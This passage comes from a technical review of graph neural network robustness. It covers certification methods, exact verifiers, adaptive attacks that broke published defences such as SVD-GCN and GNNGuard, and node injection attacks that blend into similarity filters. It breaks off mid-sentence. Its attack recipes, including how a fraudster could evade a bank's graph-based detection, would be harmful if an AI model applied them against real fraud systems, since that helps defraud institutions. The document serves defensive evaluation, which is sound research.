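Li and Wang also compared AGNNCert with Bi-RS, a smoothing method designed for attackers who add new nodes. With five edges per new node, the edge-centric version had similar certified accuracy to Bi-RS, and the node-centric version did much better. Bi-RS used 50,000 random copies and took 1,658 seconds to test Cora-ML, while AGNNCert took about 7 seconds.

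### What 200 certified changes mean on a sparse graph

AGNNCert's node-classification results are less impressive than they look. Certifying 200 changes takes at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with six links has neighbours in at most six of them, so in at least 394 the classifier labels the paper from its own words alone. AGNNCert uses the same classifier for every subgraph, so those votes are all identical and decide the result regardless of the citations.

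A node with $d$ neighbours has none in at least $T - d$ of the $T$ subgraphs, so its features alone decide the vote whenever $T$ is more than $2d$. With 30 subgraphs, this applies to every node with fewer than 15 neighbours, which includes most papers in Cora-ML. Certifying a prediction against $r$ flips requires at least $2r$ subgraphs, so any prediction certified against more flips than the node has neighbours is based on features alone.

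For the bank in the earlier example, certifying against 12 fraudulent payments takes at least 24 subgraphs. An account with ten genuine links would then have no links in at least 14 of those subgraphs. As with AuditVotes, the published comparisons don't include a network that ignores edges.

Partitioning is more useful where nodes have many neighbours. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products with about 50 links each, AGNNCert used 80 subgraphs and reached 68% accuracy, compared with 72% for the undefended model. Testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1, and each training epoch took 287 seconds instead of 3.2. With 80 subgraphs, features alone still determine the vote for products with fewer than 40 links.

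### Partitioning the training data

AGNNCert assumes that the classifier itself is sound. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, adapt the method to attackers who change the graph before training. Their defence, PGNNCert, works as follows:

1. Divide each training graph into $S$ subgraphs by hashing, and put all the subgraphs with the same number into one set.
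2. Train a separate classifier on each set.
3. Divide the test graph in the same way, and have each classifier vote on the subgraph with its number.
4. Apply the vote-gap formula, counting classifiers that the attack could have changed.

In the edge-centric version, one flip in the training data changes one set and therefore one classifier. Training has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged set always produces the same classifier. The node-centric version is weaker against flips in the training data than at prediction time, because a flipped link can alter two training sets, and for node classification both classifiers may then vote differently on the target. With 50 classifiers, the node-centric version can certify at most 12 flips, compared with 25 for the edge-centric version.

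Li and colleagues used the same eight datasets as *AGNNCert*. For graph classification, they compared PGNNCert with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of whole graphs. The table shows certified accuracy by the number of edges flipped across the entire training set:

| Data and method | 0 flips | 5 flips | 10 flips | 15 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
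| PROTEINS, edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

These budgets are tiny compared with the training data. Half of the PROTEINS graphs together contain about 40,000 edges, so ten flips amount to about one for every 4,000 edges. On Cora-ML, Li and colleagues also ran Metattack with 40 changes, more than the certificate covers, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. However, Metattack's original experiments on that graph changed about 400 edges.

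In node classification tests against attackers who add nodes to the training graph, the edge-centric version of PGNNCert did better than ordinary smoothing and one form of Bi-RS, but worse than another form. The node-centric version did better than all of them. PGNNCert has to train 50 or 60 classifiers, while the smoothing approach to poisoning in Wang and colleagues' paper trains one for every random copy. PGNNCert's classifiers can train in parallel, but each has little to learn from. Dividing Cora-ML's edges among 50 subgraphs leaves about 170 edges in each, for nearly 3,000 papers.

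Li and colleagues also cite their own 2025 work on certifying explanations, which point out the part of a graph responsible for a prediction.

### Poisoned labels and features

PGNNCert doesn't protect against false labels, because all its classifiers train on the same labels. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) certify a model against false labels without splitting the data. They found that changing one label could lower a GCN's accuracy on the karate club network by 50%.

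The method relies on the result that a very wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. This is a simpler classifier whose trained state satisfies a known set of equations. The defender can write these equations as constraints and add a yes-or-no variable for each label the attacker might change. This turns the nested poisoning problem from the first section into a single mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The program's size grows with the number of labelled nodes, which is usually small in node classification.

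The answer is exact for an infinitely wide network. For a wide but finite one, it holds with high probability, and for a narrow one it may be wrong. Sabanayagam and colleagues also give a collective version, in which the attacker must choose one set of false labels for all the test nodes. They found that for most architectures, worst-case accuracy stopped falling over a middle range of label-change budgets.

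*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same approach against altered node features, though its certificates are not exact. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact label certificates to voting ensembles. None of the three papers covers edge flips. Flipping one edge can change many of the node similarities that the support vector machine uses, whereas changing labels does not affect them.

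### Checking one network directly

Direct verification checks whether any graph within the perturbation budget would change a particular prediction. It certifies the original network instead of a vote over randomised graphs, so it doesn't lower the network's accuracy.

The answer is easiest to compute for models such as π-PPNP, described in the section on budgets, because flipping an edge changes only the random-walk weights, not the class scores. In 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that the difficulty depends on the type of budget. With only local budgets, changing edges at one node doesn't use up the budget at another, so an algorithm can improve the choices node by node until it reaches the exact worst case in a reasonable time. A global budget forces the attacker to choose between nodes, and the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.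 For global budgets, they therefore calculate a bound on the damage.

A GCN is harder to verify because an edge flip changes the weights in every layer. After the first layer, the attacker controls both the weights and the vectors they multiply. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes how Zügner and Günnemann wrote the task as a bilinear program, in which unknown quantities multiply each other. Their method splits the problem into smaller ranges and calculates a lower bound on the margin between the classes. A positive bound proves that the prediction is stable, but a negative one is inconclusive.

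### Exact verifiers and how far they reach

An exact verifier gives a definite answer if it finishes. GNNev, the tool from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, writes the network as constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each edge the attacker can flip. A solver then searches for a set of flips that makes another class score at least as high as the original. If no such set exists, the prediction is safe. GNNev starts with only the last layer and adds earlier ones only if it can't yet decide, which keeps many of the problems small.

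Tighter bounds also shorten the search. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours, and the attacker can delete two edges. At least three neighbours must remain, so the sum is at least 6. A verifier that ignored the budget would have to use a lower bound of zero.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with a search designed for GNNs. Their tool, RobLight, first marks every edge that the attacker could change as unknown. It then repeats these steps:

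1. Set all unknown edges to their original state and run the network. If the flips chosen so far already change the prediction, the search has found an attack.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest possible score for each class over all ways of filling in the unknown edges. If the original class always wins, no attack exists in this part of the search.
3. Otherwise, pick an unknown edge close to the target and search both possibilities, flipped and unflipped.

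The table shows how many verification tasks each tool finished within five minutes per task. The attacker could only delete edges.

| Tool and network | Graph | Deletions allowed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNev, three layers | Cora | Up to 50 | 2,708 of 2,708 |
| GNNev, three layers | Citeseer | Up to 50 | 3,295 of 3,312 |
| GNNev, three layers | ENZYMES (small protein graphs) | Up to 5 | 152 of 600 |
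| GNNev, four layers | Cora | 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 8,122 of 10,832 |
| RobLight, four layers | Cora | 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 10,826 of 10,832 |

In the three-layer results, the verifier checks only one rival class, which is an easier problem. On the four-layer tasks that each tool solved, RobLight took 0.22 seconds on average and GNNev took 23 seconds.

Lu and colleagues also calculated exact radii for a four-layer network on Cora. No set of deletions could change the prediction for 1,447 of the 2,708 papers, while a single deletion could change it for another 580. The graph in this test has one-way edges, and each paper receives only two on average. Any paper that receives none is automatically safe from deletions, so these results don't show that the network is robust in general. Across five graphs and three types of network, the largest radius among predictions that deletions could change was 11.

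The difficulty of verifying a prediction depends more on the size of the target's neighbourhood than on the size of the graph. GNNev verified predictions on a graph of nearly 46,000 Yelp reviews, but only for nodes with at most 200 others within three steps. ENZYMES graphs have 33 nodes on average, yet their predictions are harder to verify because every node contributes to the result.

Additions are the main obstacle to verification because a node in Cora has only a few edges to delete but about 2,700 possible new neighbours. When GNNev tested additions on node tasks, the attacker could choose from only one randomly selected incoming edge per node. RobLight's node tests covered only deletions, though it handled both additions and deletions on small molecules and proteins, with budgets of up to five. The most impressive verification results therefore don't apply to the fraudster who can add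 payments but can't delete them. A bank could still verify an account against a short list of suspicious senders.

An exact method is reliable only if its software is correct. Lu and colleagues note that, with one popular solver, an earlier verifier could wrongly report that no attack existed. GNNev has an advantage over RobLight here because GNNev's type of solver can record a proof for another program to check.

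### Choosing between the three methods

| | Randomised smoothing | Partition | Direct verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High probability, such as 99.9% per prediction | Certain | Certain for exact tools, if they finish |
| Models | Any classifier, but certifies only the vote | Any GNN, but certifies only the vote | The original network, if the tool supports it |
| Budget | Separate limits for additions and deletions anywhere | Total flips anywhere; some versions include nodes and features | Global and local limits on a chosen list of edges |
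| Cost | Often 10,000 or more runs | One run per subgraph, usually 30 to several hundred | A search for each prediction, from milliseconds to a timeout |
| Clean accuracy | Falls as noise increases | Falls as subgraphs lose edges | Unchanged |

Direct verification is the best choice for an existing shallow network when the attacker can change only a short list of edges. It can also prove that a prediction is vulnerable by finding an actual attack, whereas the other two methods can only fail to certify the prediction as robust.

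If the attacker can add edges anywhere, the defender usually has to rely on voting. Partitioning suits dense graphs and small budgets, where each subgraph has enough edges to be useful. Smoothing can set different noise levels for additions and deletions, and may certify more flips from the same vote shares, but it needs many more runs. On sparse graphs, a network that uses only node features is a useful baseline for either method.

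## Testing the defence with attacks designed against it

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate covers two edge flips at a node and an attack changes the prediction with five, the smallest number of flips that can change it is three, four or five. Likewise, if 40% of test nodes are both certified and correct at a given budget, and 70% are still correct under the best known attack at that budget, the worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 70%. A better proof can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can lower the upper one. Both bounds must be for the same model, so an attack on the base classifier gives no upper bound for the smoothed one.

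Most defences have no certificate, so attacks are the only evidence of their robustness. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had tested nearly all of them with transfer attacks, which compute edge flips on an ordinary GCN, usually with Nettack or Metattack, and then apply the same flips to the defended model. Because the flips are computed without using the defence, they can't target its weaknesses. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and every defensive step. In image classification, adaptive attacks had already broken seven of the nine defences in one well-known study.

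### Seven defences to attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each group. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that turned out to be weak.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns |
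| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model's weights |
| GRAND | Hides random node features in training and penalises inconsistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer |
| RGCN | Describes each node by a normal distribution and gives uncertain values less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median |

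They left out adversarial training, partly because a poisoning attack on it would have to account for every attack inside the training loop.

### How to build the attack

Their procedure has six steps, which a defender can follow for a new defence.

1. **Understand the defence.** Work out whether it changes the graph, the training or the network, because each calls for a different attack.
2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** Try edge flips that worked on similar models. Also try a search that needs no gradients, such as testing every single flip next to the target or its neighbours, keeping the most damaging one and repeating.
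3. **Run a gradient attack on the defended model.** Start with a fast one-step attack, then move to PGD. For poisoning, compute gradients through the whole training process, as Metattack does.
4. **Fix the gradients.** Some defences contain steps that block gradients or make them unstable. Replace or remove those steps while searching for flips, but put the full defence back before measuring the damage.
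5. **Choose a suitable loss.** Use the tanh margin instead of cross-entropy for attacks on many nodes. For a single target, use the gap between the true class and its strongest rival.
6. **Tune the attack.** Vary the number of steps, the learning rate and the starting point. A badly tuned attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

At step 3, Mujkanovic and colleagues often got better results from a new poisoning attack, Meta-PGD. Metattack chooses one flip at a time and keeps it, while Meta-PGD adjusts all candidate flips together and can reverse an early choice.

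GNNGuard shows why step 4 matters. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every two linked nodes, and removes the edge if the similarity is below 0.1. It then divides each remaining similarity by the total for the node:

$$w_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{j} s_{uj}}, \qquad s_{uv} = \begin{cases} \cos(h_u, h_v) & \text{if } \cos(h_u, h_v) \ge 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

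Further steps transform these weights and smooth them from layer to layer. Suppose a target has two genuine neighbours with similarity 0.5 and one hostile neighbour with similarity 0.05. GNNGuard removes the hostile edge. If the attacker chooses a hostile node with similarity 0.4, its edge gets 29% of the weight, close to the 33% it would get if all three neighbours counted equally.

A gradient attack may not find that better edge, because the threshold can block the gradients for edges that GNNGuard would remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues arranged the calculation so that the threshold didn't block these gradients, and raised a small constant in the formula from one millionth to one hundredth to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. The resulting attacks linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than attacks on an ordinary GCN did.

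SVD-GCN needed more work. Its approximation filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds, and the gradients through it are too unstable to be useful. The attackers therefore replaced the approximation with a simpler formula during the search:

$$\text{approx}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{approx}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the edge flips, and $\circ$ multiplies each flip by its weight in $W$, which estimates how much of that flip the approximation would preserve. The most effective flips mostly added links to high-degree nodes. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

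Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. SVD-GCN's developers had also tried an adaptive attack, but it did much less damage, even though it used fractional edge weights, which the usual rules don't allow.

### Attacking a defence that uses randomness

Randomness makes the search harder because the same flip may look useful on one random copy of the graph and useless on the next. The attacker can average the loss over $K$ random draws $s_1, \dots, s_K$ at each step:

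$$\max_{A'} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(A', X; s_k)\big)$$

If a defence drops 80% of edges at random at prediction time, the gradient from a single randomised copy of the graph gives no information about four out of five candidate edges. With 20 copies, the chance that a particular edge is missing from all of them is only about 1%.

Fixing the random seed takes less computation, since every step then uses the same random choices and the loss changes only because the flips change. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this for poisoning attacks on GRAND, where new random choices at each step made the search too noisy. They also reduced GRAND's random copies to one per training epoch to save memory. The search still got stuck unless it started from flips that had worked against ProGNN.

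An attack designed with a fixed random seed may work only for that seed. This happened with ProGNN, where the flips were harmful only if the defender trained the model with the same seed as the attacker. To avoid this, Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies of the model with different seeds and picked one at random for each step of the attack.

Whichever method the attacker uses, the final test should run the complete defence with new random draws. If the defence takes a vote, a few draws aren't enough. If an attack leaves the wrong class with 55% of the votes, a vote over 100 copies would still fail to pick that class about one time in six, compared with less than once in a thousand for a vote over 1,000 copies. If the defence uses only one draw per prediction, the tester should report how often the answer is wrong, because an attacker may be able to try again. With a 10% error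 rate, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer.

### Scoring a defence over all budgets

A defence may do well at a budget of 5% and badly at 10%, so the choice of budget can decide which defence looks best. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore run many attacks at each budget and record the lowest accuracy that any of them achieves. This gives a curve $c(b)$, where $b$ is the budget. They then measure the area between the curve and the accuracy $a$ of a network that ignores edges:

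$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db$$

The calculation stops at $b_0$, where the curve falls to $a$. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph. The scaled result is 0 for the network without edges and 1 for a model that is always right.

Suppose this network is 60% accurate, and a defended model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 10%. The area is $\frac{1}{2} \times 24 \times 10 = 120$. If the test covers budgets up to 15%, a perfect model has an area of $40 \times 15 = 600$, so the defence scores 0.20. A model that stays at 62% whatever the attacker does is very robust, but it scores only 0.05 because the edges add almost nothing to its accuracy.

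This score includes the baseline that was missing from the certified results for AuditVotes and AGNNCert. It also shows how much accuracy there is to defend. According to *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a GCN that kept its full clean accuracy under attack would score 0.61 on Cora but only 0.22 on Citeseer, where edges add less information beyond the words.

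For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the whole area under the curve instead. Their attacks fool the model on nearly every target within the largest budget, twice the node's degree, so they don't need to choose a cutoff budget.

### How much robustness was left

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each graph into training, validation and test nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues first adjusted each defence's settings to make it as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, because many defences did poorly with their published settings. They tuned the undefended GCN the same way.

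On average, scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, though less than their developers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

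The comparison with the GCN may even make the defences look stronger than they are. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, while each of these defences faced an attack that one team had just developed. Better attacks could lower the defences' scores further, but the GCN's score probably has less room to fall.

The study also released its attacked graphs, about 2,700 in total, so that others can test new defences on them. Li and colleagues ran the seven defences on this collection. The table shows some of their scores for Cora, comparing the attack designed for a GCN with the one designed for the defence in question:

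| Model | Evasion, GCN's attack | Evasion, own attack | Poisoning, GCN's attack | Poisoning, own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| RGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
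| ProGNN | – | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |

GNNGuard has the highest evasion score under the transferred attack, but scores lower than Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND when each defence is tested with an attack designed against it. Jaccard-GCN has the highest poisoning score under the transferred attack, but also loses its lead in that test.

The most damaging attack on a defence is sometimes one designed for a different defence. The poisoning attack designed for GNNGuard reduced Jaccard-GCN's score to 0.13, while the attack designed for Jaccard-GCN reduced it only to 0.23. Both defences remove edges between dissimilar nodes, so an attack that gets past one may well get past the other. In the original experiments, the adaptive attack was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, but attacks designed for ProGNN also worked well on many other models.

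This makes the collection a useful first test. If a new defence loses its advantage on any of the attacked graphs, the defender can stop testing. But passing doesn't show that the defence is robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection hadn't included the attack designed against it.

They tried only one adaptive attack on a larger graph, OGB-arXiv. For this graph, they built a version of Jaccard-GCN that compares features by cosine similarity. It somewhat resisted a transferred attack, but under an adaptive attack it was slightly less accurate than an undefended GCN.

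### Why a larger benchmark ranks GNNGuard first

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 covers more attacks, defences and graphs. It used 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to choose the models' settings. With one edge flip per target, GNNGuard was by far the best defence on the three citation graphs, misclassifying an average of 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. With five flips, its average over both kinds of attack rose to 17.6%.

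The main text names GRAND as the second-best defence, but the detailed results are less clear. With one evasion flip, GRAND misclassified 19.0% of targets on average. GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns and then prunes it, misclassified 18.3%. RUNG, which reduces the influence of neighbours with very different vectors, misclassified 18.6%, but that average excludes PubMed, where RUNG exceeded the computing limit.

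The benchmark assumes that neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method, so it excludes attacks designed against a particular defence. The flips in most of its attacks were computed on a GCN or a simplified GCN. On Cora, one evasion flip fooled GNNGuard on 7.4% of targets, GRAND on 16.3%, Jaccard-GCN on 20.8% and RGCN on 26.8%. By my calculation from the published results, the figure for an undefended GCN was 26.7%. The ranking is nearly the same as in the first column of the table above, which also uses an attack designed for a GCN. GNNGuard loses its lead only when the attacker accounts for GNNGuard's similarity check.

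Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. But this covers only step 3 of the procedure. Running an attack on the defended model may be little better than transferring it unless the attacker also repairs blocked gradients and changes the loss.

The two studies also score defences differently. The benchmark counts only targets that a model classified correctly before the attack, so a defence is not penalised for poor clean accuracy. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph of linked Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero against every attack and budget because it had deleted every edge, leaving the attacker nothing to change. Such a model would get no credit under the area score, which uses a network that ignores edges as its baseline.

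### Target choice and a simple random attack

Many earlier experiments followed Nettack's method of choosing 40 targets: ten that the model classified confidently, ten that it barely got right and 20 at random. On a sparse graph, this method selects few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. Taking degree into account when choosing targets lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed.

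In their tests on Cora, the three strongest attacks fooled undefended models on 88% of targets with one neighbour, 61% of those with five and 18% of those with 15. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such difference when the budget was a fixed percentage of the target's degree. A test with a fixed number of flips therefore mainly measures how well a defence protects poorly connected nodes, and the tester should report results for each range of degrees.

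Model settings also affect an attack's success rate. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning models on validation nodes, rather than using fixed settings, changed the rate by about five points on average and by as much as 19 points in some cases. They tuned for accuracy on the clean graph, while Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned for robustness, which is another reason the two groups' results differ.

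The benchmark also includes a simple attack called L¹D-RND. For each flip, it randomly chooses whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest total feature values around it. It never trains a model or computes a gradient, and it attacked 50 targets on Cora in 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

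This attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on the citation graphs. Against defended models, it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It did best against GRAND, where it beat every other attack in 26 of 30 settings. Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences rely on adversarial edges following the pattern produced by optimised attacks, and that links to high-degree nodes don't fit this pattern.

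These results also cast doubt on the benchmark's rankings. If a nearly random attack does more damage than six optimised ones, the optimised attacks were poorly suited to the defence. GRAND must be less robust than those six attacks alone suggest, and an attack designed for it might lower the estimate further.

### If the attacker doesn't know the defence

A common reply is that real attackers rarely have the knowledge that adaptive attacks require. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data, and that transferred attacks are therefore relevant to security. Bahi adds that robustness is a central concern in fields where people have reason to attack the model, and a more theoretical one elsewhere. For a bank, the most realistic test might simulate an attacker who sees only part of the graph and knows nothing about the model.

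But a defence that relies on secrecy can fail when the secret gets out, and an attacker may not even need to know it. A fraudster who makes his account look like those of ordinary customers will get past a similarity filter whether or not he knows the bank uses one. He can also learn by trying different payments and seeing which accounts the bank blocks. The adaptive result measures how much protection would remain if he succeeded, while the transferred result measures protection only against someone who doesn't adapt.

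Adapting may also have a cost for the attacker. Li and colleagues studied this with their own defence, GOOD-AT, which learns what adversarial edges look like instead of relying on a fixed rule:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph, then attack it with PGD to produce a set of adversarial edges.
2. Train a small network, the detector, to tell those edges from the original ones. It uses the features and GCN vectors of the two nodes that each edge joins.
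3. Repeat with new attacks to get up to 20 detectors.
4. At prediction time, remove every edge that at least one detector flags, then run the GCN on what remains.

GOOD-AT was tested against two attacks that had access to its detectors. One used only edge flips that the detectors missed. The other added the detectors' output to its loss so that the search would avoid suspicious edges. Both attacks reduced GOOD-AT's robustness, but their flips were also much less harmful and had little effect even on a GCN with no defence.

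Li and colleagues hypothesise, but don't prove, that the more harmful adversarial edges are generally less like genuine ones and so easier to detect. Other results suggest that how much damage an attack must give up to avoid detection depends on the detector. The attack on GNNGuard still did considerable damage while choosing similar nodes, and Jo and colleagues' attack evaded tests of unnoticeability with little loss of effectiveness.

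On the collection of attacked graphs, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on Cora under every evasion attack, close to the maximum of 0.61. But none of those attacks was designed against it, and the test was transductive, so the detectors could have partly memorised which edges were genuine. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the test nodes left out of training, and GOOD-AT still did better than the other defences. The evidence that it withstands adaptive attacks comes from two attacks by its own developers, and SVD-GCN also seemed reasonably robust at that stage.

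Li and colleagues describe a weakness in their own defence against poisoning. Gradient-based poisoning attacks put nearly all their flips around the training nodes, so the defence trains the GCN on test nodes instead, using classes predicted from their features alone. It scored about 0.46 on Cora under every attack in the collection, far above the other defences. An attacker can get around it by placing the flips between test nodes, but Li and colleagues report that this makes the attack much less effective.

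### Using certificates to choose targets

To direct attacks at nodes with small certified radii, Wang and colleagues multiply the loss at each node $u$ by a weight based on its radius $K_u$:

$$w(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{K_u}}$$

A node with a radius of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a radius of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Any existing attack can use the weighted loss.

With a budget of 20% of the edges in Cora, the weights made all four attacks in the experiment stronger. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary GCN after each attack:

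| Attack | No weights | Weights from node degree | Weights from certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy (evasion) | 71% | 70% | 66% |
| PGD with a margin loss (evasion) | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| Minmax (poisoning) | 62% | 61% | 55% |
| Metattack (poisoning) | 68% | 66% | 62% |

Weights based on degree helped much less than weights based on the certified radius, so the radius is a better guide to which nodes are vulnerable. Random weights made the attacks weaker. The radii also take little compute to estimate. For evasion, Wang and colleagues used only 200 noisy copies at 90% confidence and updated the radii every ten steps. An attacker can accept much looser estimates than a defender, because a wrong radius wastes only a few of the attacker's flips but would invalidate the defender's guarantee.

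These experiments attacked an ordinary GCN, not a smoothed classifier, so they didn't break any certificates. Keeping the certified radii secret gives a defender little protection, since an attacker who knows the graph can train a similar model and estimate them. Adversarial training helped only slightly. In one test it raised accuracy under attack from 73% to 76%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 73%. Defenders can use the same weights to strengthen their own tests.

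### Adaptive tests in new defences

Some newer work tests against attackers who know the method, as Guerranti and colleagues did for contrastive learning. Two defences from November 2026 show how much the tests still vary.

*RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that generates synthetic graph structure and adds it to the training graph. In the standard test, Metattack changes the graph before this step. In an adaptive test with a budget of 25%, the attacker changes the finished graph before the classifier trains on it. Another version of this attack computes gradients through the step that selects edges. The defence still improved robustness in these tests, but the paper limits its conclusion to the attacks and the single budget it tried. Attacking the finished graph tests the classifier hard, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could mislead the generator with well-chosen edge flips in the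 original graph.

*GPromptShield* (2026) concerns prompt tuning, which adapts a trained GNN to a new task by training a small added component. Its tests include the collection of attacked graphs from Mujkanovic and colleagues, along with Metattack and random edge changes. The collection is a harder test than Metattack alone, but its attacks were designed against the seven older defences, so it can't reveal weaknesses unique to *GPromptShield*'s design.

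## Attacks and graphs that an edge budget does not cover

An edge budget assumes an attacker who only flips edges among a fixed set of nodes. A fraudster can also open new accounts, rewrite the text on existing ones, or spread small changes over a year. Even when the attacker only flips edges, a budget or defence that makes sense on Cora may not suit a graph that is much larger or less homophilous.

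### New nodes that blend in

In a *node injection* attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and links. On a social network, this requires only fake accounts, whereas flipping edges between existing users requires control of real accounts. The budget for node injection limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that, on a GCN without its nonlinear steps, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge attack with the same budget. For each hostile edge between a target and another node, the attacker can put a new node between the two, give it features that have the same effect on the target, and then adjust them to do more harm. The comparison favours injection because it counts a new node with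 two links as one edge flip.

Adjusting the features also makes the attack easier to stop. Each step makes the new node less similar to its target, so defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes, such as GNNGuard, lost little accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for similarity to the attack's objective:

$$\max \; L\big(f(A', X')\big) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w} \text{sim}(X_w, r_w)$$

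Here $w$ runs over the $k$ injected nodes, $r_w$ is a weighted sum of the features of $w$'s neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to blend in. This objective is called HAO. The table shows the highest accuracy any defence reached under TDGIA, an existing injection attack, with and without HAO. Computers is a graph of products that people buy together.

| Graph | Similarity-based, no attack | Similarity-based, TDGIA | Similarity-based, TDGIA with HAO | Hardened, TDGIA with HAO | Network that ignores edges |
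|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| OGB-arXiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 63.6% | 52.5% |

In all four cases with HAO, a defender relying on similarity would have done better to discard the graph. Chen and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary GCN, so the attacker didn't need to know which defence was in use.

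The hardened models, which combine adversarial training with a step that rescales each node's vector, held up much better. But when the same attack targeted selected nodes in OGB-arXiv, even the best hardened model was only 42.5% accurate. An operator can look for signs that the model doesn't use, such as an account that receives most of its links from accounts opened in the same week.

### Certifying predictions against new nodes

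The usual edge certificate compares graphs with the same nodes, so it doesn't cover new nodes, such as newly created accounts. If the noise only deletes edges, the defender can work around this by assuming that the graph already contains $\rho$ isolated nodes, which don't affect predictions because they send no messages. An attacker who injects $\rho$ nodes with up to $\tau$ links each then adds at most $\rho\tau$ edges. But ten nodes with five links each add 50 edges, and certifying 50 additions requires noise that deletes more than 98.6% of the graph's edges.

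Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, delete nodes as well as edges. Their noise removes each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node, with all its links, with probability $p_n$. A link disappears if the noise deletes it or the node at the other end, which happens with probability $x = p_e + p_n - p_e p_n$. The probability that all injected nodes end up isolated is then at least

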